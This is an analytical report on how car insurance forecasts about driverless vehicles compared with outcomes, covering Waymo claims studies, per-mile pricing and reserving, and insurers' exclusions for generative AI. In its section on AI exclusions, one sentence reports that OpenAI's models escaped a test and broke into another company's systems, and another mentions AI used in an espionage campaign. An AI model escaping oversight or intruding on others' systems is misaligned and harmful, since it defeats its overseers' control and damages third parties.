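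Premiums have kept rising. In 2017 KPMG valued the whole American car insurance market, including commercial vehicles, at $247 billion. Premiums written on private cars alone reached $358.97 billion in 2024, up 13% from $316.66 billion in 2023, according to Autobody News' *Top U.S. Auto Insurers Expand Market Share in 2024, Led by Progressive*.

Claims took an estimated 65% of the premium earned in 2025, which puts losses at about $240 billion. Carrier Management reports that American property and casualty insurers had a combined ratio of 93% that year, their best in a decade, because of strong results in home and car insurance. Subtracting the 24.4% expense ratio that Nyce and colleagues give for personal car insurance in 2014 leaves 69% for claims, and car insurers probably did somewhat better than the average. The exact percentage does not affect the conclusion, because losses on private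 cars would have been as low as KPMG's $125 billion only if claims had taken just a third of premiums.

The table splits the change since 2013 into its parts. Police reported about 5.7 million crashes in 2013 and 6.1 million in 2023, according to NHTSA, while the number of vehicles grew by about a fifth. Crashes per vehicle therefore fell by roughly 10%, though NHTSA changed its survey method in between. The remaining growth is the increase in the actual cost per accident.

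| Change from 2013 to 2025 | KPMG's model, at steady growth | Actual, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | × 1.06 | × 1.20 |
| Accidents per vehicle | × 0.62 | × 0.90 |
| Cost per accident | × 1.52 | × 1.78 |
| Total losses | × 1.00 | × 1.92 |

Losses were therefore nearly twice what the model implied. Accidents per vehicle account for more than half of the gap, cost per accident for about a quarter, and the number of vehicles for the rest. If KPMG assumed that more of the rise in repair costs would come after 2025, it must have assumed a smaller early fall in accidents, and its error on cost was larger.

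The largest error was about technology. KPMG expected the government to require new cars to exchange radio messages from about 2022, and it expected partial automation to spread from 2017. The government proposed the radio requirement but never adopted it. Automatic braking spread instead, and by the figures given earlier it reduced property damage claims by only about 3.6% in 2023. Faster adoption of driver assistance alone would not have made the forecast accurate, because cars with automatic braking have only about 13% fewer of these claims.

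Inflation explains part of KPMG's error on cost. Its loss figures for 2040 were in nominal dollars, as Insurance Journal noted, so its projected 52% increase had to cover general inflation as well as more expensive parts. American consumer prices rose by about 38% between 2013 and 2025. If KPMG allowed for inflation of 2% a year, or 27% in total, unexpected inflation accounts for about half of the error, and the other half comes from repair and injury costs that grew faster than it allowed. KPMG did foresee that sensors would make repairs more expensive, an effect that Swiss Re and HERE left out of their projection.

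### Other forecasts that have come due

Accenture's forecast for 2025 was the most precise and the furthest from the outcome. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Autonomous Vehicles Will Add US$81 Billion in New Premiums for Auto Insurers* forecast new premiums over eight years of $64 billion for cyber insurance on vehicles, $14 billion for product liability and $3 billion for public infrastructure, an average of about $10 billion a year. Intelligent Insurer's *$81bn new biz from autonomous vehicles to offset motor premium decline* gave an annual figure of $15 billion.

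The world market for cyber insurance, for every kind of business, was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, had about 2,500 of them late that year, so $15 billion would have been $6 million per Waymo car. Accenture also counted partly automated cars, but insurers have mostly covered those under ordinary policies.

Accenture correctly predicted that premiums would rise at first, although ordinary claims costs drove the increase. It expected revenue to start declining in 2026, and figures for that year are not yet available. It projected a fall of up to $25 billion by 2035, which Carrier Management reported as 12.5% of the market. That implies a market of $200 billion, but private car premiums already exceed $350 billion and rose by more than $25 billion in 2024 alone.

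Celent's scenario ended in 2022. In 2024, private car insurance alone still made up 35% of American property and casualty premiums (Dahl 2025, *NAIC*). Celent's figure of 39% included commercial vehicles. If those still account for about an eighth of car insurance, the comparable share in 2024 was about 40%. The scenario was wrong about the size and timing of the decline, but Celent gave it no probability, so it should not be judged as a forecast.

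Celent became more confident in 2016, when *The End of Auto Insurance* (Light, 2016) modelled losses up to 2030 and Celent expected insurers' car business to shrink over the following 15 years. Celent (2019) still forecast a decline but said insurers had more time, because developers were pooling their resources to do work that few could afford alone, and many had switched from selling cars to running taxis in limited areas with easy driving conditions. That was a good reading of the technology, and few other forecasters revised their forecasts in public.

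KPMG's 2017 update forecast that in 2024 most travel within cities and their suburbs would be on demand, not in personal vehicles. This was badly wrong. Ride-hailing remained a small part of American travel, and the number of vehicles on the road kept growing.

Moody's expected automatic braking and similar features to raise insurers' profits for five to ten years, because crashes would fall before prices did. Profits reached a high in 2025, near the end of that period. But Carrier Management reported that American property and casualty insurers lost money on underwriting for several years before 2024. Large price increases are a likelier cause of the recovery than a technology that cuts claims by about half a percentage point a year.

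Pinsent Masons' *Driverless cars pose threat to motor insurance market value, study finds* reports BCG and Morgan Stanley's projection that the market could shrink by up to 40% by 2030, and by 80% in some countries by 2040 if there were "heavy disruption". Hook (2016), in *Technology to ‘dramatically’ drive down auto premiums and disrupt industry*, gives their starting point for American premiums as $221 billion a year, so a 40% fall would leave about $133 billion. To reach that, the private car market would have to shrink by nearly two thirds in the five years from 2025. A fall of any size by 2030 now looks unlikely.

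The forecasters also thought carmakers and technology companies would take much of the business. BCG and Morgan Stanley expected 55% of drivers to buy insurance from a company outside the industry. Tesla has tried hardest. Its premiums grew by 44% in 2025 to nearly $1.4 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the private car market. One of its insurers, Tesla Insurance Company, had a loss ratio above 115% in both 2024 and 2025, so it paid out more in claims than it collected in premiums, before expenses.

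### Carmakers' dates

KPMG's 2015 paper took its dates partly from what manufacturers had announced or were reported to be planning. Cadillac would have hands-free motorway driving in 2017, and between 2014 and 2017 several companies would have systems that steer in traffic jams. Google would have a fully driverless car by 2020. Ford's chief executive had said that such cars would probably be on the market within five years, and Nissan had announced in 2013 that it would produce one by 2020. KPMG marked the 2020 date as industry speculation for Cadillac, Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Volvo.

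Most of the forecast dates for driver-assistance systems were about right. Cadillac's system went on sale in 2017, and Tesla released Autopilot a year earlier than listed. The dates for driverless cars were wrong for every carmaker on the list. None was selling one in 2020. Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public that year, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

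A carmaker that promises too much may attract investors and recruits before anyone can check its claims. But carmakers' engineers know the technology best, so the companies' announced dates had some value as evidence. KPMG, however, treated the announcements as products on the way and made no separate allowance for the chance that the hardest part would take much longer. The Highway Loss Data Institute avoided this problem by forecasting only features already on sale.

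### What insurance executives expected

KPMG's *Automobile insurance in the era of autonomous vehicles* (2015) also reports a survey of senior insurance executives. Their companies collected almost $85 billion in car premiums, but the sample was small. The reported percentages are consistent with 31 respondents.

Of the executives KPMG surveyed, 97% expected driverless vehicles to have little or no impact on their business in the next five years. For six to ten years ahead, from 2021 to 2025, 49% expected little or no impact, 35% a somewhat significant impact and 16% a larger one. KPMG reported that most saw no significant impact within a decade. This made the executives sound more sceptical than they were, since just over half expected an impact that was at least "somewhat significant" on KPMG's own scale by 2025. As a group, they still expected the impact too soon.

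The respondents were much closer than KPMG, though. Asked a separate question, 32% said that driverless vehicles would have no material impact on the industry within ten years, and they were right. KPMG had called the respondents' caution a cause for concern.

One reason to call this inertia is that few respondents had studied the question. Only 29% felt very knowledgeable about driverless vehicles, 74% considered their companies unprepared, and 68% had budgeted nothing for them. Of those who had not hired outside help, 64% said the impact was too far off. Someone who always predicts little change within five years will usually be right, so a correct forecast doesn't show that they thought about the question. The same habit of predicting little change hurt GEICO with telematics.

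Some of the executives' answers do show judgement about this technology in particular. Fifty-five percent expected regulators to slow adoption and only 13% expected them to speed it up, whereas KPMG was counting on a government requirement to accelerate it. Seventy-one percent expected replacement parts to become more expensive, and none expected them to get cheaper. The executives also knew how slowly drivers replace their cars, since they insure cars of every age.

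The Bank of England's survey found a similar division in Britain. Technology firms expected driverless cars much sooner than insurers did, and the earliest and latest answers were almost two decades apart. Claus and colleagues averaged the answers and projected that 47% of cars on British roads would be driverless in 2040. They assumed that the average car would travel 41% further, because people would share cars and use them more. They expected the claims cost per car to fall by 23%, but the cost per mile to be about 40% lower for a driverless car than for one with a human driver. With safer driverless cars and quicker adoption, the projected market shrank by 41% instead of 21%. They also expected claims costs per car to rise in the near term, which most of the American forecasters missed.

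The executives' caution probably came more from incentives than from analysis. An insurer that sells one-year policies loses little by waiting. One that had cut prices or closed its car business in 2015 because of KPMG's model would have given up a market in which claims later doubled and premiums rose to match. But waiting also spared insurers from forming a precise view, so an outsider can infer from their inaction only that they did not expect a large change soon, not whether they expected one in 2030 or 2060.

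The executives' confidence about profits was less well founded. If driverless vehicles arrived, 84% expected claims to become less frequent and 71% expected lower premiums per policy, yet 68% thought underwriting profits would stay the same. KPMG's point about fixed costs is a good objection to that last view, whenever the vehicles arrive.

### Projections now in circulation

Recent forecasts extend further ahead or cover fewer vehicles. Goldman Sachs expects the cost of car insurance to fall from about $0.50 a mile in 2025 to about $0.23 in 2040, according to InsurTech Magazine (2025). These figures are too high for the average American car, since private car premiums in 2025 came to roughly $0.10 a mile, based on 289 million vehicles travelling about 12,600 miles each. The forecast makes more sense for driverless taxis, which carry paying passengers in cities and need much higher coverage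 limits. If it does refer to them, Goldman Sachs expects insurance for a driverless taxi in 2040 to cost more than twice as much per mile as insurance for an ordinary car does now, before inflation.

The consultancy Milliman expects driverless cars to make up less than 3% of insured vehicles by 2035. KPMG projected in its 2017 update that they would be the norm by that year, and Moody's projected that the technology would be standard on all new cars by then.

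Swiss Re's study of Waymo's cars, which InsurTech Magazine also cites, found 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over the same distance. If 3% of vehicles were driverless, as in Milliman's figure, and drove as far as the rest, property damage claims across the market would fall by about 2.6%. Taxis drive further than private cars, and if each driverless car covered four times the usual distance, the reduction would be nearly 10%. Automatic braking may reduce claims by about as much over the same period, based on the earlier estimate of half a percentage point a year.

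## Driverless cars: claims data and prices since 2023

The projections that the insurance market would shrink came out before anyone had claims data on driverless cars. Waymo's taxis have since driven far enough for researchers to compare their claims with those of human drivers, and at least one insurer now charges less for the miles a car drives itself. But a large American insurers' association says there is still too little evidence to set different prices.

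### Eleven claims in 25 million miles

The most direct evidence is the Swiss Re study mentioned above of third-party liability claims involving Waymo's cars, which the two companies published together in December 2024. Waymo (2024) reported nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Based on Swiss Re's records, which cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, human drivers would have had 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo's cars therefore had 88% fewer property damage claims, as already mentioned, and 92% fewer injury claims.

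The researchers adjusted the human figures to match the areas where Waymo operates. Because newer cars have more crash-avoidance features, they also compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% in that comparison, so crash-avoidance features explain little of the difference.

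An earlier version covered only 3.8 million miles. Insurance Portal reports that it found 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%. The Waymo rate was based on just three claims, and the estimate improved as the miles accumulated.

Waymo, which supplied the claims data, had an interest in the result. Swiss Re, which supplied the benchmark, reinsures car insurers and could gain business from driverless fleets. Both injury claims were still open at publication, so the study measures how often people claimed but gives little idea of what the claims will cost.

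### The insurers' own researchers

IIHS, which American car insurers fund, has less reason to flatter Waymo, since its funders would lose business if driverless taxis replaced many private cars. Its July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used crash reports instead of insurance claims. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

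The reports include many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues compared these cars with all drivers in police crash records for the same urban areas, who covered 222 billion miles. Both sets of figures left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

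Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had two crashes, its rate was 3% higher than the human rate. Phoenix's large share of the miles does not explain the overall result. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo would have had about 192 crashes over the same miles. It had 64, or 67% fewer. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent than those of human drivers.

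Some of the study's choices count against Waymo. The researchers included doubtful cases, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that about half of all human crashes never reach the police. Other differences favour Waymo. Nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Nearly half the crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets.

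The 68% is lower than Swiss Re's 88% partly because the IIHS study counted crashes regardless of who caused them, while Swiss Re counted liability claims. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo would seldom owe a liability claim for the other 54.

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's newer estimate that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over 271 million miles. That is 3.1 fewer per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had only 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's cities, so Waymo must have used a benchmark at least twice as high. Unreported crashes would explain part of the gap, but if a third of injury crashes go unreported, as IIHS says,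 the human rate is still only about 2.2 per million miles.

### Why nine claims are both too few and enough

The credibility rule described earlier gives full weight to 1,082 claims, so nine claims get a weight of √(9 ÷ 1,082), or about 0.09. An insurer that blended Waymo's record with the human average on this basis would expect

0.09 × 9 + 0.91 × 78 ≈ 72 claims

and would give a discount of about 8% for a car with 88% fewer claims. Restating the standard in miles, much as actuaries restate it in insured cars, avoids penalising Waymo for having few claims. At the human claim rate, 1,082 claims would take about 350 million miles, so the study gets a weight of 0.27. The estimate then falls to 59 claims, a discount of 24%.

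Luck is very unlikely to explain Waymo's low number of claims. If its cars were as prone to claims as human drivers, the average would be 78 claims. Nine would be almost eight standard deviations below that, and the chance of nine or fewer would be less than one in a billion billion. For injury claims, where the average would be 26, the chance of two or fewer would be about two in a billion.

Researchers can therefore call the result strong, because nine claims are ample evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer claims, but an insurer has to decide how many fewer. Nine claims would be unsurprising if the true average for that distance were anywhere from about 4 to 17, so an insurer that charged for nine might face nearly twice as many. Cost is even more uncertain. The standard for loss cost given earlier requires ten times as many claims, and by that standard the weight is about 0.03.

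Even 17 claims would be 78% below the human figure, however, and the blended estimates of 59 and 72 are far above 17. They are too high because the formula uses human drivers as its "other information", although nine claims have already shown that human drivers are a poor guide. Jang instead blends each city's record with Waymo's record in other cities. Using 648 crashes over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, Jang gives Phoenix's own data a weight of 0.46 and Austin's 0.12. These weights imply a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half.

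Predicting the rate in a new city is much harder. For Miami, Jang's model gives a 95% range from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to set a price. Its middle estimate, 0.7, is less than a quarter of the lowest rate in the four existing cities. Jang also warns that every software update changes the risk being insured, so claims from 2024 partly reflect software that is no longer in use. The analysis uses crashes that operators must report regardless of fault, which are more than ten times as common as liability claims.

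An insurer also cannot apply Waymo's record to another company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco the driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had 59 to 64 crashes per million miles, compared with 14 for Waymo. Cruise's rate was also significantly higher than the human benchmark. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

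The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members write 53% of American car insurance, has called for "credible claims data". According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, NAMIC wants data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before insurers charge differently for automated miles. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), to the US Senate, NAMIC supports a bill that would make every operator report its mileage, and questions whether the industry's own data are complete and reliable.

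NAMIC is right that the data cannot yet support a precise price, especially for a new city or a new company. But they are more than enough to show that the rate charged for ordinary human drivers is much too high for Waymo in the places it already serves.

### Half price for a Tesla that drives itself

Lemonade, the insurer that bought Metromile, has not waited for such data. On 2 September 2026 it began offering Tesla owners in Missouri 50% off every mile driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after launching the product in Colorado and Indiana. It charges the standard rate for miles the human drives (Phillips, 2026, *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla*). The owner has to watch the road and be ready to take over, so the record of Waymo's driverless cars is no evidence for this price.

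Lemonade's managers told investors that the 50% discount came from data they had analysed, and that public data showed savings at least as large. They also said that comparable customers were about 70% more likely to buy the new product than the ordinary one, which is a commercial reason for a generous discount. Lemonade's car business had $239 million in yearly premium, which at the average American premium is fewer than 200,000 cars, only some of them Teslas. It probably had far fewer than 1,082 claims from miles with the system switched on, so the discount must rest partly on judgement.

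An insurer can halve its price per mile only if claims per mile fall by more than half, assuming its expenses and profit per mile stay the same. In the earlier example, $150 of the $200 premium went on claims and $50 on expenses and profit. A $100 premium would leave $50 for claims, so claims would have to fall by two thirds.

Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Suppose, with invented figures, that claims cost 6 cents a mile on motorways and 14 cents in cities, and that a driver covers equal distances on both. The insurer's standard rate for claims is the average, 10 cents. If the driver uses the system only on motorways, claims on the automated miles will be 40% below average even if the system has no effect on safety. An insurer that halved its rate for those miles would collect an average of 7.5 cents a mile, while its claims still averaged 10. Telematics insurers had a similar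 problem because the drivers who volunteered for monitoring were safer. Comparing automated and human miles on the same kind of road would avoid the mistake, but Lemonade has not said publicly whether it did this.

Lemonade will have to include the discount in the rates it files with state regulators, and outsiders can often read those filings. A filing shows the size of a discount, but insurers can often keep the model and claims data behind it confidential as trade secrets. For commercial fleets, even the price is usually private, because many states exempt large commercial customers from rate filing.

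### Cover for robotaxis

On 16 September 2026 Waymo and Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, announced an agreement for Waymo's planned European service. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) lists fleet, general liability and product liability cover, as well as claims handling and safety research. *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026) names London and Munich as the launch cities.

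Charging by the mile suits a fast-growing fleet. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which implies about 4,000 in October 2026. An insurer charging a fixed yearly premium would collect the same amount even as the fleet's mileage multiplied.

Insurance prices for robotaxis would be hard to compare with those for ordinary cars even if they were public. PYMNTS reports that 38 American states regulate how much liability cover a self-driving vehicle must carry. Arkansas requires at least $750,000, and California requires $5 million. An ordinary Californian driver needs only $60,000 of cover for all the injuries in one accident. Legislators chose these minimums, so the differences between states do not show how insurers see the risk.

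### Whether prices led or trailed deployment

In late 2022, Tesla opened its system to every American customer who had paid for it. Lemonade's 2026 price came more than three years later, but still earlier than most competitors' and probably before Lemonade had enough claims data of its own to support it.

Allianz Partners reached its agreement before Waymo began commercial service in Germany. This is weak evidence of foresight, because a taxi company generally needs insurance before it can carry passengers. Allianz also had six years of American experience to look at, as Waymo had been carrying the public in driverless cars in Phoenix since 2020. The agreement shows that Allianz thought the risk acceptable on terms that remain private.

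Ordinary car insurers have hardly changed their prices in response to driverless cars, and for now this is correct. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 and reached 271 million by late September, adding about 10 million a month. American cars travel about 3.6 trillion miles a year, on the figures used earlier, so Waymo drives roughly one mile in every 30,000. Even a fivefold increase would make it one in 6,000. Ignoring driverless cars when setting 2026 rates caused a smaller error than misjudging the price of bumpers would. NAMIC's caution matters mainly to the few insurers that get requests for quotes from robotaxi companies or Tesla owners.

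### From the driver's insurer to the manufacturer

When a driver causes a crash, the victim claims against the driver, whose insurer pays. The human generally remains responsible when using a supervised system, so Lemonade still carries the risk on its half-price miles. A driverless car has no driver who could be negligent. In an analysis covered by Insurance Portal, Brett Horn and Suryansh Sharma of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS found it "hard to see" how the owner could be liable. They expected car insurance to become product liability insurance, paid for by the carmaker or the supplier of the driving system.

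Horn and Sharma thought owners could not stop buying liability cover until highly automated cars were widely available, each state had changed its insurance rules, and the new cars had replaced a large share of the old ones. In the meantime, some cars will drive themselves on one stretch of road and need a human on the next. Insurers are having to consider policies that separate the driver's liability from the vehicle's, according to Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025).

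A product liability claim is harder to prove than a claim against a driver. The victim of a careless driver has to show, for example, that the driver ran a red light. Someone suing a manufacturer usually has to show that the product was defective, which may take experts who can examine software and sensor records. That is not worth paying for over a $4,000 repair. Britain dealt with this in a 2018 law that makes a self-driving car's insurer pay the victim first and lets it then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. NAMIC, an insurance trade group, wants American states, not Congress, to settle such questions.

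The move will also distort insurers' statistics, because claims that leave personal policies, as in KPMG's model, can look like a fall in accidents.

Some claims will not reach an outside insurer. Companies with large fleets commonly pay the first part of every loss themselves, either directly or through an insurance company they own, called a captive. Suppose an operator pays the first $1 million of each claim and has 1,000 claims in a year, of which three exceed that amount. Its insurer pays towards those three and may never get details of the other 997. If the operator's software halves the number of minor collisions, the insurer's loss figures will not change. Waymo raised $5 billion in October 2026, so it could afford to pay ordinary claims itself, and California accepts proof of self-insurance in place of a policy.

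When operators cover their own losses, it is harder for insurers to get the credible data that NAMIC wants. Operators that are more confident in their cars have reason to keep more of the risk, which leaves insurers with less data. Swiss Re could count Waymo's eleven claims because Waymo took part in the study.

### Reserving for automated trucks

Commercial auto insurers, which would cover automated trucks, paid more in claims and expenses than they earned in premiums (a combined ratio above 100%) in every year from 2011 to 2024 except 2021, when the pandemic had reduced claims, according to the Actuarial Review account of the 2025 reserving conference. They also had more adverse reserve development than the rest of the property and casualty industry. The Milliman speakers, Brekk Hayward and Melissa Huenefeldt, blamed prices that had been too low for years, despite double-digit increases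 in many states. They also cited investors who fund lawsuits and concerns about abuse of the courts.

Hayward and Huenefeldt described three ways to estimate how many accidents automated trucks will have. An actuary can take human accident records and remove those caused by phones, tiredness, alcohol and inattention, which lowers the estimate of driver-related accidents by about 45%. Comparing automated and human crash rates directly gives a larger reduction, since Waymo reports 78% fewer injury crashes. If there are too few records for either method, actuaries can rely on engineers' assessments.

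The 45% figure is probably the safer starting point for trucks. Waymo's figure comes from cars on city streets, and none of the driverless crashes that IIHS studied happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 miles an hour. Long-distance trucks travel mostly on motorways, weigh many times more than cars and take much longer to stop.

The speakers expected fewer minor claims but more potential for large and complicated ones, a change that can mislead the chain-ladder method even when total losses fall. Suppose, in an invented example, that a group of human-driven trucks produces $40 million of minor claims, all paid in the first year, and $60 million of large claims, a tenth of which the insurer pays in the first year. It pays $46 million of the $100 million in year one, so the actuary learns to multiply first-year payments by about 2.17. Automation then removes three quarters of the minor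 claims and none of the large ones:

| | Human drivers | Automated trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Minor claims | $40 million | $10 million |
| Large claims | $60 million | $60 million |
| Total | $100 million | $70 million |
| Paid in first year | $46 million | $16 million |
| Chain-ladder estimate of total | $100 million | $35 million |

The insurer still owes $54 million on the automated trucks, but it would reserve only $19 million if it used the old multiplier. Its managers would then overestimate the trucks' safety and might cut prices, although the true saving is 30%.

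To avoid this, Hayward and Huenefeldt suggested grouping claims by manufacturer, software developer or fleet operator instead of by driver and region, and reviewing assumptions more often. Grouping by software would also show an insurer how many of its customers one bad update could affect. But each group would have fewer claims, which brings back the credibility problem, and a new software supplier would start with no claims history.

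Actuaries disagree about whether automated vehicles will make claims develop faster or slower. Hayward and Huenefeldt expected longer delays in reporting and settlement, because investigators would have to examine the technology and decide who was liable. Jang expects claims to emerge faster because the vehicles carry sensors. Both could be right if operators learn of a crash within seconds but disputes over liability take years to resolve.

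## Artificial intelligence: exclusions, new policies and prices

Researchers could judge Waymo's taxis because they knew the number of claims and the miles driven. For most other uses of AI, insurers in 2026 had neither figure. Businesses were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to answer customers and draft documents. Some had begun using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, such as moving money. Insurers had seen few confirmed losses from any of this, but more than 60 American insurance groups had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Far fewer companies sold cover for it.

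### When insurers noticed AI

Since 2008, North American actuaries have run a yearly survey that asks risk managers to choose the most important emerging risks from a list. The list used to include "disruptive technology", which covered AI along with other inventions. The table shows its rank among the risks that respondents put in their top five. The figures up to 2024 come from Schraub and Rudolph (2025), *18th Emerging Risk Survey*, and the 2025 figure comes from the Society of Actuaries' *Mid-Year 2025 Emerging Risks Survey Snapshot* (2025).

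| Survey | Rank of disruptive technology |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 4th |
| 2022 | outside the top five |
| May 2023 | 1st |
| 2023, full survey | 3rd |
| May 2024 | 1st |
| November 2024 | 3rd |
| May 2025 | 1st |
| January 2026 | 1st, as "adverse AI outcomes" |

The full survey normally takes place in November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most of the 2022 answers probably came just before the release. Risk managers were therefore less worried about new technology just before the AI boom than a year earlier. Part of the later movement comes from differences between the short and full surveys, as disruptive technology came first in every short May survey and third in both full surveys after ChatGPT. Schraub and Rudolph warn that the May results are more volatile and that respondents tend to give too much weight to recent events.

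The 2026 result is hard to compare with the others because the organisers replaced "disruptive technology" with the more specific risk of adverse outcomes from AI, according to The Actuary's *The Risks Reshaping 2026*. They also cut the list from 23 risks to 17. Li, in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*, calls a single year's ranking "a sentiment read more than a forecast". Li adds that technology risk has been in the top three since 2022, but in 2022 that risk was cyberattacks.

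The 2026 survey asked senior executives which risk would affect them most in 2026 and which would affect them most three or more years ahead. For 2026, they most often chose financial volatility (25%), shifts in world trade and politics (19%) and extreme weather (14%). For the later period, 27% chose adverse AI outcomes, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI and Geopolitical Shifts Top Emerging Risks for Insurance Industry in 2026* (2026). The executives seem to have expected the main trouble from AI in 2029 or later, though the survey did not ask how large the losses would be.

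Businesses reacted more slowly than the people the actuaries surveyed. Allianz asks companies and risk specialists around the world to name their biggest risks. AI ranked tenth in 2025, two years after ChatGPT's release, and second in 2026, when 32% of respondents chose it (Allianz Commercial, *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026*, 2026).

A few companies were much earlier. In 2018 Swiss Re warned about opaque and biased algorithms in its annual SONAR report on emerging risks, and Munich Re began insuring the performance of AI models. Munich Re's product is the better evidence of foresight because the company could lose money on it. But the concern at that time was software that predicts or classifies, and neither company is known to have forecast the spread of chatbots.

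### The standard exclusions

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafted the year 2000 exclusions and is now part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. The exclusions took effect in January 2026.

General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some copying in advertisements. The form CG 40 47 removes all three for claims arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work, which a builder relies on after a job is finished. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes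 Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports these differences, based on Verisk's descriptions of the forms.

The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusion forms broad. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and otherwise works conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, however small AI's part in the work. In a 2026 survey by ServiceTitan, which makes software for contractors, 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect from AI, up from 17% the year before.

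ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line that passes thousands of faulty products before anyone notices. A camera that only sorts products into good and bad does not write or draw anything, but a lawyer could argue that each classification is a response. Courts may have to decide, as they did with the old wording that insurers tried to apply to NotPetya.

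Verisk has since begun drafting exclusions for AI agents. It confirmed this on 10 July 2026, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had already disclosed an espionage campaign that used AI to carry out attacks.

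### How many insurers use them

Rosanes reports that the marketplace Trades Coverage searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Minnesota was the only state without one. Each record concerns a single state, so one insurer that files nationwide creates dozens of them. If 60 insurance groups were responsible for all the records, they would have an average of about 68 each.

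The number of independent decisions is smaller still. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings in the first months of 2026, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%, according to Insuraviews data in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a guide from the insurance agents' association Big “I”. Most of the wording followed ISO's, so some of the sixty groups with similar exclusions may simply have adopted an available form without making their own forecast about AI.

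Regulators have rarely rejected insurers' requests. CSIS cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that states had approved more than 80% of them. Insuraviews found an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%. The approval rates probably differ because Insuraviews also counted undecided filings. On its figures, regulators approved about 98% of the filings they decided.

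An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may still leave it out of its policies. Big “I” calls such filings a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters can apply to selected customers. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, noted in November that some of the 60 groups had not yet used their exclusions.

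Nobody has published a count of the policies that exclude AI or of those that do not mention it, but the available evidence suggests that most still do not mention it. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, wrote in April that many existing insurance programmes still covered AI losses under traditional policies. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were silent on AI. Professional liability insurance has changed faster. Research by the broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers in this line went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it completely.

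The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that neither mention nor exclude them. Rosanes describes AIUC's report in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC gains if businesses and insurers decide that ordinary policies are unsuitable. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and staff from insurers and brokers also co-wrote the report, but the figure remains an estimate because insurers do not measure this exposure.

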